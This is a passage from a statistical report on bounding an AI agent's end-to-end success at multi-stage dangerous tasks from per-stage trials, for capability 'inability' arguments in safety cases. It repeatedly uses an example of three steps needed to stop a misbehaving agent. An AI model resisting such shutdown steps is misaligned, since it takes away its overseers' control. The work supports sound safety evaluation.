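According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing "Implement paper" in one run. They calculated it with a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior, a description of how plausible each success rate is before the test. Their prior treated all success rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible for each of the four stages, and treated the four rates as independent.

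After ten failures at a stage, the plausibility of a success rate p is proportional to (1 − p)^10, and the average rate, weighted by plausibility, is 1/12. Because the beliefs about the four stages are independent, the calculation can draw each rate separately and multiply them. The reported bound is the 97.5th percentile of this product. Treating the product as the chance of end-to-end success also requires an assumption about how stage outcomes depend on each other, such as independence.

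Independent beliefs about the stages' success rates can produce a low upper bound without any data. With 20 stages and no trials, independent uniform priors imply a 97.5% probability that the product of the rates is below about 1 in 200,000, because an evaluator with such beliefs expects at least a few of the rates to be low. An evaluator who was sure that all 20 stages had the same rate, and considered every value of it equally plausible, would get a bound of 0.6 instead.

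For the published record, the effect goes the other way. If an evaluator believes that all four stages have the same success rate, every failure counts against all of them, and the bound on the product falls to about 1 in 18,000. But the bound on the shared rate is 0.086, which is also the bound on end-to-end success if the stages always succeed or fail together. Changing the beliefs about the rates therefore does not remove the need to know how the stages depend on each other.

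The 97.5% in the Bayesian bound is the probability, given the priors and the data, that the product is below the bound, whereas the 97.5% attached to 0.088 is a confidence level. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues decline to compare the reported bound with their own results for this reason.

Using a higher-percentage interval does not protect against a wrong assumption. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, an early report on the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, notes that even a 99.99% interval did not contain the measured rate for the task with the lowest milestone estimate. The report advises against using the milestone method for critical decisions on realistic tasks.

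### The cost of a very small limit

If nothing is assumed about dependence, excluding a success rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes roughly 30,000 failures. These can come from full runs, from one stage or from several stages pooled. With four stages and valid history caps, 32 failures are enough, eight at each stage. A developer who wants to rely on 32 trials instead of 30,000 therefore needs strong evidence that the caps are valid.

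Phuong and colleagues tried to learn more from failed trials by having an expert help when an agent fails a stage every time. At each step, the model proposes several actions, and the expert checks them from most to least likely and picks the first that seems useful. Choosing the action in position i multiplies the estimated success probability by 1/(i(i + 1)).

Even if the model's most likely action is always right, each step halves the estimate, so a stage with ten easy steps gets a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were consistently too low and had little relation to the measured success rates. Underestimates make an inability argument look stronger than it is, so this method can't replace the missing trials.

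Stage trials can still save time. Suppose a task takes eight hours, and the agent usually reaches the last stage but always fails there. If that stage takes 15 minutes, 30,000 trials of it take 7,500 hours of agent time, whereas the same number of full runs would take 240,000. The trials can run in parallel, so 7,500 hours may be feasible.

The saving is smaller if the agent usually fails at the first stage, because evaluators can stop a full run as soon as the agent fails. They can still save time by testing a later stage that is shorter than the first, but that stage must be hard and unavoidable, and somebody has to build a starting point for it that doesn't hinder the agent.

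## Positive dependence, negative dependence and shared ability

Evaluators may know the direction of dependence between stages without knowing its strength. Stages are positively dependent if the probability that they all succeed is at least the product of their individual success probabilities, and negatively dependent if it is at most that product. Independent stages meet both definitions. The table gives the bounds for the task with four stages that each succeed with probability 0.1, and for the earlier example of stopping a misbehaving agent in three steps with success probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

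| What evaluators know about dependence | Four stages at 0.1 | Three steps at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| It is positive | 0.0001 to 0.1 | 0.504 to 0.7 |
| It is negative | 0 to 0.0001 | 0.4 to 0.504 |

Positive dependence raises the lower bound to the product of the stage probabilities but leaves the upper bound at the smallest of them. The upper bound doesn't change because an agent whose stages all succeed or all fail together has positively dependent stages and reaches that bound. Negative dependence lowers the upper bound to the product and leaves the lower bound unchanged.

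Multiplying the stages' success probabilities is therefore cautious in an inability argument only if dependence is negative or absent. Evidence that an agent's successes tend to coincide does not help a developer who wants an upper limit below 0.1, but it does help someone who claims that a system works. For example, if the three shutdown steps are positively dependent, the guaranteed probability of stopping the agent rises from 0.4 to 0.504.

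### A shared ability

Positive dependence arises easily when something varies between runs and affects every stage. Suppose the agent reads the documentation carefully in 10% of runs and then passes each stage with probability 0.9. In the other 90%, it passes each stage with probability 1/90, or about 0.0111. Within each kind of run, the stages are independent. Every stage still has a success rate of 0.1:

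0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0111 ≈ 0.1

But the probability of end-to-end success is

0.1 × 0.9⁴ + 0.9 × 0.0111⁴ ≈ 0.066

which is 656 times the product. The careful runs account for almost all of it, since the others add only about one success in 73 million runs.

The difference would appear at the second stage of full runs. Of every 100 runs that pass the first stage, about 90 are careful ones, so the conditional success rate is 0.81 at the second stage and rises to 0.90 at the third and fourth. The hidden-variable example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues is the extreme case, with stage probabilities of 1 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.0111.

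The result is worse for the developer if attackers can choose which kind of run they get. For example, the agent might read the documentation carefully only under one of ten prompts that the evaluators used equally often. An attacker who finds that prompt succeeds in 66% of runs (0.9⁴). This exceeds even the weakest-link bound of 0.1, because that bound applies only to the mixture of prompts in the test.

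To generalize the example, let θ be the probability that a given run passes a stage. It stays the same throughout a run but varies from run to run. Suppose also that the stages are independent once we know θ, which statisticians call conditional independence. A run with ability θ passes all k stages with probability θ^k, so

P(all k stages succeed) = E[θ^k]

where E stands for the average over runs. The product rule gives (E[θ])^k, because it averages first and multiplies afterwards. The average of the powers is never less than the power of the average, so a shared ability of this kind always makes dependence positive. The stages don't have to be equally hard, provided that runs with more ability do at least as well at every stage.

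### What the variance of ability allows

If θ is always 0.1, the product rule is right. The more θ varies, the further end-to-end success can rise above the product. For two stages, the excess equals the variance of θ, because E[θ²] is the squared mean plus the variance. For four stages, the mean and variance limit E[θ⁴] but don't determine it.

Take a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1. E[θ⁴] is largest when a small share w of runs always succeeds and all the others have the same low ability a. The mean and variance then require

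w + (1 − w)a = 0.1

w(1 − w)(1 − a)² = 0.01

Rearranging the first equation gives (1 − w)(1 − a) = 0.9. Dividing the second equation by the square of this gives w/(1 − w) = 0.01/0.81 = 1/81. Hence w = 1/82 and a ≈ 0.089, and

E[θ⁴] = 1/82 + (81/82) × 0.089⁴ ≈ 0.012

To see that no other distribution does better, consider the function

q(θ) = θ⁴ + (1 − θ)(θ − a)²(θ + 1 + 2a)

The θ⁴ and θ³ terms cancel when we multiply this out, so q is quadratic and its average depends only on the mean and variance of θ. The part added to θ⁴ is never negative between 0 and 1, so E[θ⁴] is at most the average of q. It is zero at θ = a and θ = 1, the only two values in the distribution above, so that distribution reaches this upper bound.

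The smallest E[θ⁴] also comes from two kinds of run. Half the runs have no ability and half have ability 0.2, which gives 0.5 × 0.2⁴, or 0.0008. The same calculations for other standard deviations, always with a mean of 0.1, give these limits:

| Standard deviation of θ | Lowest end-to-end success | Highest end-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00022 |
| 0.03 | 0.00013 | 0.0012 |
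| 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0.047 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If ability has a standard deviation of only 0.03, end-to-end success can be as high as twelve times the product, because about one run in 900 could then be certain to pass every stage. With a mean of 0.1, the largest possible standard deviation is 0.3. Every run then has an ability of either 0 or 1, and end-to-end success equals the weakest-link bound.

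By Hölder's inequality, the upper limit of 0.012 also holds if each stage has its own ability θ instead of a shared one, as long as each θ has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01 and the stages are independent given all four values. The evaluators can't learn the variance from separate stage trials, so they would have to measure how often two stages succeed in the same run.

### Why stages might help or hinder each other

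On a fixed task, only things that vary between runs create dependence between stages. The agent might recall a useful command in one run and not in another, find the right manual page by luck, or settle on a good or bad plan at the start and keep to it. If the model always knows how to use a certain tool, this raises its success rate at every stage that needs the tool, but it doesn't make some runs better than others.

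Fixed knowledge matters when evaluators average over several targets. Suppose an agent knows the software on one of ten networks and passes every stage there, but passes none on the other nine. Each stage has an average success rate of 0.1, and so does the whole attack, but multiplying the stage averages gives a lower figure. The stages are independent on any one network because the outcome there is certain, so the error comes from averaging over the networks before multiplying.

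Negative dependence can arise when stages compete for a limited budget of tokens, time or money. Suppose the agent always commits most of its budget to one of the four stages, chosen at random. It passes that stage with probability 0.37 and each of the others with probability 0.01. Every stage then has a success rate of

(0.37 + 3 × 0.01)/4 = 0.1

but the probability of passing all four is 0.37 × 0.01³, or about 1 in 2.7 million. The product rule gives a figure 270 times higher, so it would be cautious for this agent.

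A few unusually able runs can reverse this. If 1% of runs pass each stage with probability 0.9, they alone contribute 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or 0.0066, to end-to-end success. This is 66 times the product, even if a tight budget makes all the other runs fail. To claim that dependence is negative, a developer would have to show that fewer than about 1 in 6,600 runs are this able. A plausible argument about competition for the budget would not be enough evidence, nor would a few hundred stage trials.

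### Success rates by task length

Researchers have tried to learn how failures accumulate by studying how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Most of the data come from METR, which measures a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that runs still on track have a fixed chance of failing in each further minute of human time. Doubling a task's length then squares the success probability, as the product rule would for two independent halves. Ord judged that the resulting curve fits the data about as well as METR's own, which has one more parameter, and saw this fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed.

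Early evidence suggested that the hazard is not constant. If it were, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that it is only a sixth to a quarter.

Ord gave up the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change over time, had fitted METR's data with a shape parameter of about 0.6 for most models. Values below 1 mean that the hazard falls as the task goes on. If an agent passes tasks of some length 10% of the time, a shape of 0.6 implies that it passes tasks four times as long 0.5% of the time, which is fifty times the 0.01% given by multiplying four 10% chances together. The log-logistic curve, which METR uses, gives 3.5% if its slope parameter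 is 0.8. Ord notes that the two curves fit about equally well but differ greatly for very short and very long tasks, so these data are a poor guide to low success rates.

Even a perfectly measured curve compares different tasks, so it would not show what happens within a task. Suppose an agent passes each hour of work with probability 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.1 on hard ones, independently from hour to hour. If half the tasks are easy, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Applying the product rule to the 50% one-hour rate would give 6% for four-hour tasks. The hazard appears to fall, although it is constant within every task, because the longer successes come almost entirely from easy tasks. Ord warned of this effect in a 2025 footnote.

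Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that if a log-logistic curve puts the 80% length below a quarter of the 50% length, a falling, constant or rising hazard within tasks could have produced that curve. Human minutes are also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily outside that range.

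Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task to distinguish the possibilities. Requiring an agent to succeed in two independent runs squares its probability of success on that task. If the hazard is constant, doubling the task's length does the same, so the rate of succeeding twice should match the single-run success rate on tasks twice as long. If it matches the single-run rate on tasks less than twice as long, doubling the length lowers success more than requiring a second run does, so the hazard rises within tasks.

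In a preprint that Zhao cites, the 50% length for succeeding in all four runs was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single run, while a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. Zhao's own analysis found no evidence of a falling hazard in any model. For the five most capable models in METR's older data release, including GPT-5, it pointed to a rising one. In the newer release, nine of ten leading models seemed to have a rising hazard when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks that humans had been timed on. Zhao's method assumes that the difficulty of tasks, relative to their length, has the same distribution at every length.

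If the hazard rose during a task, multiplying success rates from short tasks would overestimate end-to-end success, which would make an inability argument conservative. But a rising hazard doesn't show that the stages are dependent, because the hazard also rises when stages are independent and later ones are harder. If evaluators test those later stages directly, the measured success rates already include the extra difficulty, and their product would be correct.

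Repeated runs of whole tasks can't show how stages depend on each other either. Zhao reports a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when METR ran a model several times on the same task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the outcomes had been independent. This shows that tasks differ greatly in difficulty for a given model, but not which stages a failed run would have passed.

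### Errors that lead to more errors

Controlled experiments give more direct evidence. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without error less than half the time. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance of an error-free run would take about 69 turns to fall below half.

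To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It also affected larger models, although the largest were almost perfectly accurate after a long, error-free history.

How this affects a product depends on which success rates go into it. Suppose a model passes the first of two steps with probability 0.9. It passes the second with probability 0.9 after a success but only 0.5 after a failure. Its overall success rate at the second step is

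0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

Multiplying the two overall rates gives 0.77, but the true probability of passing both steps is 0.81. The product is too low because the second rate includes runs that had already failed the first step. If the evaluators test the second step from a prepared start with an error-free history, they get 0.9 for that step, and the product is the correct 0.81.

Prepared starts can err in the other direction when an agent reaches a milestone after failed attempts, because a clean prepared start leaves those attempts out of its history. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20% across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks, and that the models tended to repeat errors of a similar structure. If this also happens to agents on dangerous tasks, prepared-start rates would be too high, which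 is the safer error in an inability argument. But the history may also contain useful discoveries, and neither experiment measures the net effect.

Self-conditioning doesn't affect every model. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. For realistic agent tasks, Sinha and colleagues reviewed failures that other researchers had annotated and estimated that 20% on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They caution that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. The percentages are also shares of failed runs, so they don't measure how much more often the agents would have succeeded without self-conditioning.

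### Error rates for isolated steps

Multiplying the steps' success rates is more reasonable if the steps are prevented from sharing a history. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system gives each move to a fresh model call that sees only the information needed for that move. It samples answers until one leads all others by a fixed number of votes. The system completed more than a million moves without a mistake.

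The calculation behind the system multiplies the success probabilities of the steps. Isolating the steps removes the dependence that comes from a growing context, but samples for the same step can still share a mistake. If each sample has a 90% chance of being correct, all wrong samples give the same answer, and the first answer to lead by three votes wins, the correct answer wins 99.9% of the time. If a step is so confusing that the chance is only 40%, the correct answer wins 23% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues discard outputs with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because they think these signs may indicate correlated errors.

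Success over a million steps is weak evidence of independence. If each step had a 1 in 10 million chance of failing, the whole task would succeed with a probability of at least 0.9 under any dependence, and 0.905 if the steps were independent. Isolated steps also differ from a dangerous task in which one agent makes a plan, remembers what it has found and changes its approach.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) instead fits records of agent runs to a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. A statistical test did not reject the fitted chain for any of seven agent frameworks. However, the test compares only how long runs take to succeed, so it could miss dependence between intermediate stages. The chain's probabilities are also conditional rates, because they come from continuous runs, so even a correct chain wouldn't justify multiplying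 rates measured from prepared starts.

### Dependence in a quantitative risk model

Developers and regulators also multiply step probabilities when they have no trial data. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a way to estimate risks such as the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They break an attack into steps, ask experts how likely each is to succeed, and multiply the answers.

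Each estimate is supposed to be conditional on success at the earlier steps. If the experts do give conditional probabilities, multiplying them is the chain rule, which is valid under any dependence, and not the product rule for independent stages. Such estimates are hard to give because attackers who have passed several steps are likely to be more skilled than average, and an expert has to picture those attackers rather than typical ones. In the shared-ability example, the correct estimate for the second stage is 0.81, but an expert who pictured an average run would say 0.1. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by fixing the type of attacker in each scenario, such as an amateur or a state, although skill still varies within each type.

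They suggest that attacker skill may be a common cause of success at several steps, and that it could be modeled as a separate variable that influences all of them. Where the cause is unknown, they suggest a copula, a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint distribution with a chosen degree of dependence. Their cyber example uses neither method, for simplicity.

Disagreement between experts raises the same issue as variation between runs. Suppose one expert gives each of four steps a probability of 0.19, and another gives each 0.01. Their average is 0.1 per step, and the product of the averages is 0.0001. But multiplying each expert's own estimates first and then averaging the two products gives 0.00065. Murray and colleagues avoid multiplying averages across experts by taking all the estimates in each simulation draw from the same expert.

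Their formula for alternative routes does assume independence. If two routes each succeed with probability 0.1, the formula gives a 0.19 chance that at least one works. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2, so the assumption makes little difference. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model also ignores the possibility that more people attempt an attack when it is more likely to succeed. This omission could matter more, because multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate would then underestimate the expected number of successful attacks.

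## Tightening the upper bound with joint measurements

Evaluators can learn something about how stages depend on each other by letting the agent attempt two or more of them in the same run. The probability that a run passes both stage i and stage j is the joint probability of the pair, written pᵢⱼ. A run that passes every stage also passes every pair of stages, so

P(all k stages succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢⱼ

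This also works for groups of three or more stages. Adding a stage to a group cannot raise its joint probability, so the enlarged group never gives a worse bound.

Evaluators can measure stages 3 and 4 together by putting the agent in the prepared start for stage 3, letting it continue into stage 4 from whatever state it reaches, and counting the runs that pass both. They would have to complete stage 2 for the agent mid-run to measure stages 1 and 3 together. As with single stages, the bound applies to full runs only if full runs pass the pair no more often than the test runs do.

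Suppose four stages each succeed with probability 0.1, stages 1 and 2 both succeed with probability 0.02, and stages 3 and 4 both succeed with probability 0.03. End-to-end success is then at most 0.02, a fifth of the weakest-link bound. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.03 would assume that the two halves of the task are independent. An agent with the same measurements could reach the 0.02 bound by passing all four stages in 2% of runs, only stages 3 and 4 in another 1%, and at most one stage in the rest.

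### What independent pairs allow

If every pair has joint probability 0.01, which is 0.1 × 0.1, then any two of the four stages are independent. The product rule may still not hold for all four together, as in the following 1,000 runs.

| Result of the run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passes all four stages | 10 |
| Passes only stage 1 | 90 |
| Passes only stage 2 | 90 |
| Passes only stage 3 | 90 |
| Passes only stage 4 | 90 |
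| Passes none | 630 |

Each of the four stages succeeds in 100 of the 1,000 runs, and any two succeed together in ten, as they would if the stages were independent. But the probability of end-to-end success is 0.01, a hundred times the product of the four stage probabilities. A run that passes stage 1 has only a one in ten chance of passing stage 2, but a run that passes both always passes the other two.

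An agent could behave like this if 1% of its runs were exceptionally able and it spent its whole budget on a single stage in each of the others. The able runs add positive correlation between stage successes, which the negative correlation from the single-stage runs cancels for every pair. Evaluators would have to test at least three stages together to detect the dependence.

Larger groups help, but slowly. If each stage succeeds with probability p and the stages in every group of m are independent, end-to-end success is at most p^m, the joint probability of any one group. Berend, Ernst and colleagues (2024), in *Exact expressions for the maximal probability that all k-wise independent bits are 1*, prove that a task with k stages can reach this limit exactly when

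p ≤ 1/(k − m + 1)

If four stages each succeed with probability 0.1, the condition holds for pairs and groups of three, so the limits are 0.01 and 0.001 respectively. Only a full run, which tests all four stages together, can lower the limit to 0.0001.

When p = 0.1 and every pair of stages is independent, the upper bound is 0.01 for tasks of up to eleven stages. For longer tasks, it falls only gradually, following a formula that Berend and colleagues restate from earlier work. *The Maximal Probability that k-wise Independent Bits are All 1* (2008) gives a rule for when every group of three stages is independent, in which the bound is p times the pairwise bound for a task with one fewer stage.

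| Stages, each at 0.1 | Product | Highest end-to-end success if every pair is independent | Highest if every group of three is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 11 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.0011 | 0.00011 |

### Correlation between stages

Evaluators might summarize paired results as a correlation coefficient ρ, which is 0 if two stages are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. For outcomes that are either success or failure, the correlation determines the joint probability:

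pᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + ρ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))

When two stages each have success probability 0.1, the probability that both succeed is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. If every pair of stages has a correlation of 0.2, this probability is 0.028 for each pair, so end-to-end success is at most 0.028. Four stages reach this bound if 2.8% of runs pass all of them, 7.2% pass only stage 1, 7.2% pass only stage 2, and so on for stages 3 and 4, with the remaining 68.4% passing none.

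Even with a correlation of only 0.2, this bound is 280 times the product, 0.0001. To lower the bound to the product, some pair of stages would need a correlation of −0.11, which means they would hardly ever succeed in the same run. That is almost the lowest correlation possible for two stages with success rates of 0.1.

When stages differ in difficulty, their correlation can be small even if their positive dependence is as strong as possible. Suppose one stage succeeds with probability 0.01, another succeeds with probability 0.5, and every run that passes the first also passes the second. Their correlation is only 0.10, the maximum possible at these success rates. Evaluators should therefore report joint probabilities as well as correlations.

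If the correlation of 0.2 comes entirely from a shared ability, and the stages are otherwise independent, the variance of that ability is 0.018. The method in the previous section then gives a range of 0.0022 to 0.022 for end-to-end success. Without that assumption, the range is 0 to 0.028, so the assumption lowers the upper bound only slightly.

Some sets of correlations are impossible. For example, if stage 1 always has the same outcome as stages 2 and 3, then stages 2 and 3 cannot be independent unless their outcomes never vary. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, prove that the joint probabilities pᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ/c are always possible when c is at least as large as every stage's success probability and at most 1. One way to produce these values is to let a favorable condition hold in a share c of runs. When it holds, each stage i succeeds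 independently with probability pᵢ/c, and when it doesn't, every stage fails.

### The linear program

The smallest joint probability is not always the best upper bound that the measurements support. Linear programming, which Hailperin applied to Boole's problem, finds the best one. Write each possible result of a run as a pattern s of ones and zeros, such as 1101 for a run that passes every stage except the third, and let x(s) be its probability. For four stages whose single and joint probabilities are all known, the program is:

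- Maximize x(1111).
- Every x(s) is zero or more, and all 16 add up to 1.
- For each stage i, the x(s) of the patterns that pass it add up to pᵢ.
- For each pair, the x(s) of the patterns that pass both stages add up to pᵢⱼ.

Minimizing x(1111) under the same constraints gives the lower bound.

With three stages, we can solve the program by hand. There are eight patterns and seven equations, so once we choose the probability t that all three stages succeed, the equations determine the other seven probabilities. The next table gives the solutions for two cases in which every pair of stages is independent. The first is the three steps needed to stop a misbehaving agent, with success probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the second is three stages that each succeed with probability 0.1.

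| Stages that succeed | Three steps at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 | Three stages at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | t | t |
| Only 1 and 2 | 0.72 − t | 0.01 − t |
| Only 1 and 3 | 0.63 − t | 0.01 − t |
| Only 2 and 3 | 0.56 − t | 0.01 − t |
| Only 1 | t − 0.45 | 0.08 + t |
| Only 2 | t − 0.48 | 0.08 + t |
| Only 3 | t − 0.49 | 0.08 + t |
| None | 0.51 − t | 0.73 − t |
| Range of t that keeps every entry at zero or above | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0 to 0.01 |

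If each pair of shutdown steps is independent, the range narrows from 0.4 to 0.7 down to 0.49 to 0.51, close to the product of 0.504. The program's upper bound of 0.51 is also lower than the smallest joint probability, 0.56. For the hard stages, end-to-end success could still be 0.01, ten times the product of 0.001. Paired tests therefore help much more with a claim that a safeguard works than with a claim that an agent is incapable.

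The program can also improve on the smallest pair when stages are hard. Suppose that, in 1,000 runs, each of four stages succeeds 100 times. Stage 1 succeeds together with each of the other stages 42 times, but any two of the others succeed together only ten times. The smallest joint probability is 0.01, so at most ten runs pass everything. A closer count gives a lower limit:

1. The 100 runs that pass stage 1 contain 3 × 42 = 126 successes at the other stages. Allowing one per run leaves at least 26 extra successes.
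2. A run that passes stage 1 and two others has one extra success and contains one pair of other stages. A run that passes all four stages has two extra successes and contains three such pairs.
3. There are only 3 × 10 = 30 coinciding pairs among the other stages. At least 26 go with the extra successes, one for each, and every complete run uses one more pair than it has extra successes.
4. At most four runs can therefore pass all four stages.

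The program finds the same limit, 0.004. We can write this bound as a weighted sum of the measured probabilities:

p₁ − (p₁₂ + p₁₃ + p₁₄) + (p₂₃ + p₂₄ + p₃₄) = 0.1 − 0.126 + 0.03 = 0.004

A run that passes everything contributes 1 − 3 + 3 = 1 to this sum, and every other pattern contributes at least zero, so the sum is at least the probability of end-to-end success. The weights that give the lowest such bound solve a second linear program, called the dual, whose minimum equals the maximum in the original program. A developer could publish the weights in a safety case, and a reviewer could check them against the 16 patterns without solving either program.

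The limit of 0.004 is sensitive to measurement error. If stage 1 coincided with each of the others in 40 runs per 1,000 instead of 42, the program would return 0.01. Reliably distinguishing joint probabilities of 0.040 and 0.042 would take roughly 40,000 paired runs. Evaluators should therefore replace the equations with upper and lower confidence limits, which keeps the program linear. Equations based on raw estimates may have no solution, because estimates from separate samples can be inconsistent.

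Other knowledge can also serve as a constraint. *Fréchet optimal bounds on the probability of a union with supplementary information* (Hoppe and Nediak, 2008) includes the example of a limit on how many events can happen together. If at most one of the three shutdown steps could fail in any run, the failures would never overlap, so the probability of stopping the agent would be exactly 0.4.

A laptop can easily handle the 1,024 patterns of success and failure for ten stages. For long tasks, even checking whether a list of joint probabilities is consistent is NP-hard, as Boros notes, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. If all stages have the same success probability and all pairs have the same joint probability, evaluators can group the patterns by number of successes. The program then has only k + 1 unknowns, or 101 for 100 stages.

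### Bonferroni-type bounds

Mathematicians have also derived many formulas that bound the probability of at least one event from single and joint probabilities. To use them here, let the events be stage failures. The probability that stages i and j both fail is

fᵢⱼ = 1 − pᵢ − pⱼ + pᵢⱼ

The probability of end-to-end success is one minus the probability that at least one stage fails, so an upper bound on success requires a lower bound on that failure probability.

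By Bonferroni's second inequality, end-to-end success is at most 1 − F₁ + F₂, where F₁ is the sum of the stages' individual failure probabilities and F₂ is the sum, over all pairs of stages, of the probability that both fail. For the three shutdown steps with pairwise independence, this gives 1 − 0.6 + 0.11 = 0.51, the same upper bound as the linear program. For four pairwise independent stages that each succeed with probability 0.1, it gives 1 − 3.6 + 4.86 = 2.26, which doesn't constrain the probability because it exceeds 1.

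The Dawson–Sankoff bound uses the same two sums more effectively:

P(at least one stage fails) ≥ 2F₁/(r + 1) − 2F₂/(r(r + 1))

where r is one plus the whole-number part of 2F₂/F₁. In the four-stage example with uneven pairs, F₁ is 3.6, F₂ is 4.956 and r is 3. The probability of at least one failure is therefore at least 0.974, and end-to-end success is at most 0.026. According to Boros, this is the exact solution of a smaller linear program by András Prékopa, which uses only the two sums and groups the patterns by number of events.

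Here the Dawson–Sankoff limit equals the average of the six joint success probabilities. *On upper and lower bounds for probabilities of combinations of events* (Frolov, 2020) derives that average directly as an upper bound on the probability that all events happen. The smallest of the six is never higher than their average, so evaluators who know each joint probability should use the smallest one instead. Averages over larger groups of events give tighter bounds. *Bivariate Binomial Moments and Bonferroni-type Inequalities* (Ding and Seneta, 2015) extends an inequality of Fréchet's based on such averages to two sets of events, and shows that it improves as the groups grow.

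Other formulas keep more detail about the individual pairs. De Caen's bound, from *A lower bound on the probability of a union*, sums fᵢ²/(fᵢ + Σⱼfᵢⱼ) over the stages, with j running over the other stages. Kuai, Alajaji and Takahara (2000), in *A lower bound on the probability of a finite union of events*, give a formula that is never worse than de Caen's or Dawson and Sankoff's. Hoppe, in *Improving probability bounds by optimization over subsets*, applies the Dawson–Sankoff formula to subsets of the events and keeps the best result. For a single pair of failures, the formula returns that pair's joint success probability.

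Boros and colleagues simplify the dual by requiring the weight of each pair to be the sum of two numbers, one for each stage in the pair. A computer can then find the best weights without checking every pattern. The weights in the example have this form, with −3/2 for stage 1 and 1/2 for every other stage, so this method also gives the limit of 0.004.

| Method, applied to the four stages with uneven pairs | Upper bound on end-to-end success |
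|---|---|
| Smallest stage probability | 0.1 |
| De Caen | 0.041 |
| Dawson–Sankoff | 0.026 |
| Kuai and colleagues | 0.026 |
| Smallest joint probability of a pair | 0.01 |
| Hoppe | 0.01 |
| Boros and colleagues | 0.004 |
| Full linear program | 0.004 |

In this example, several of the published formulas do worse than picking the smallest pair.

The Kounias and Hunter–Worsley bounds are upper bounds on the probability of at least one failure. They therefore raise the lower bound on end-to-end success, which doesn't help an inability argument because that needs a lower upper bound. Hunter and Worsley connect the stages in a tree, a network without loops, and subtract fᵢⱼ from F₁ for every connection. F₁ counts a run with r ≥ 1 failed stages r times, and at most r − 1 connections can join those stages, so the run still counts at least once after the subtraction. Kounias uses only trees in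 which one stage connects to all the others.

For the shutdown steps with independent pairs, connecting step 3 to the other two limits the probability of at least one failure to 0.6 − 0.03 − 0.06 = 0.51. The probability of stopping the agent is therefore at least 0.49, as in the table. Ramachandra and Natarajan prove that the Hunter–Worsley bound is the best possible whenever every pair is independent. They also show that pairwise independence lowers the limit on the probability of at least one failure by at most a quarter.

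### Joint results under other conditions

Sometimes evaluators have tested all the stages together, but under tighter conditions than the ones that matter. Suppose that with a limit of one hour per stage, each of four stages succeeds with probability 0.09 and all four succeed together with probability 0.001. With two hours per stage, tests of separate stages give 0.1 each. A run that completes the task only under the longer limit must pass at least one stage in its second hour. By Boole's inequality, end-to-end success with two hours per stage is at most

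0.001 + 4 × (0.1 − 0.09) = 0.041

This is less than half the weakest-link bound, provided the agent doesn't work differently in the first hour when it knows it has a second hour.

Rüschendorf presents the general form of this calculation as an improved Fréchet bound. In *Marginal and Dependence Uncertainty*, Bartl, Kupper and colleagues (2022) consider it unrealistic to assume that the probabilities of single events are known exactly. They prove that the improved upper bound is the best possible when only upper limits on these probabilities are known. If the exact probabilities are known, a better bound may exist.

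### The cost of measuring joint success

This section has so far treated the joint probabilities as known exactly. If n independent paired runs produce no joint success, the upper confidence bound on the joint probability is about ln(1/α)/n, the same as for full runs. Showing that the joint probability is at most 0.0001 therefore again takes about 30,000 runs.

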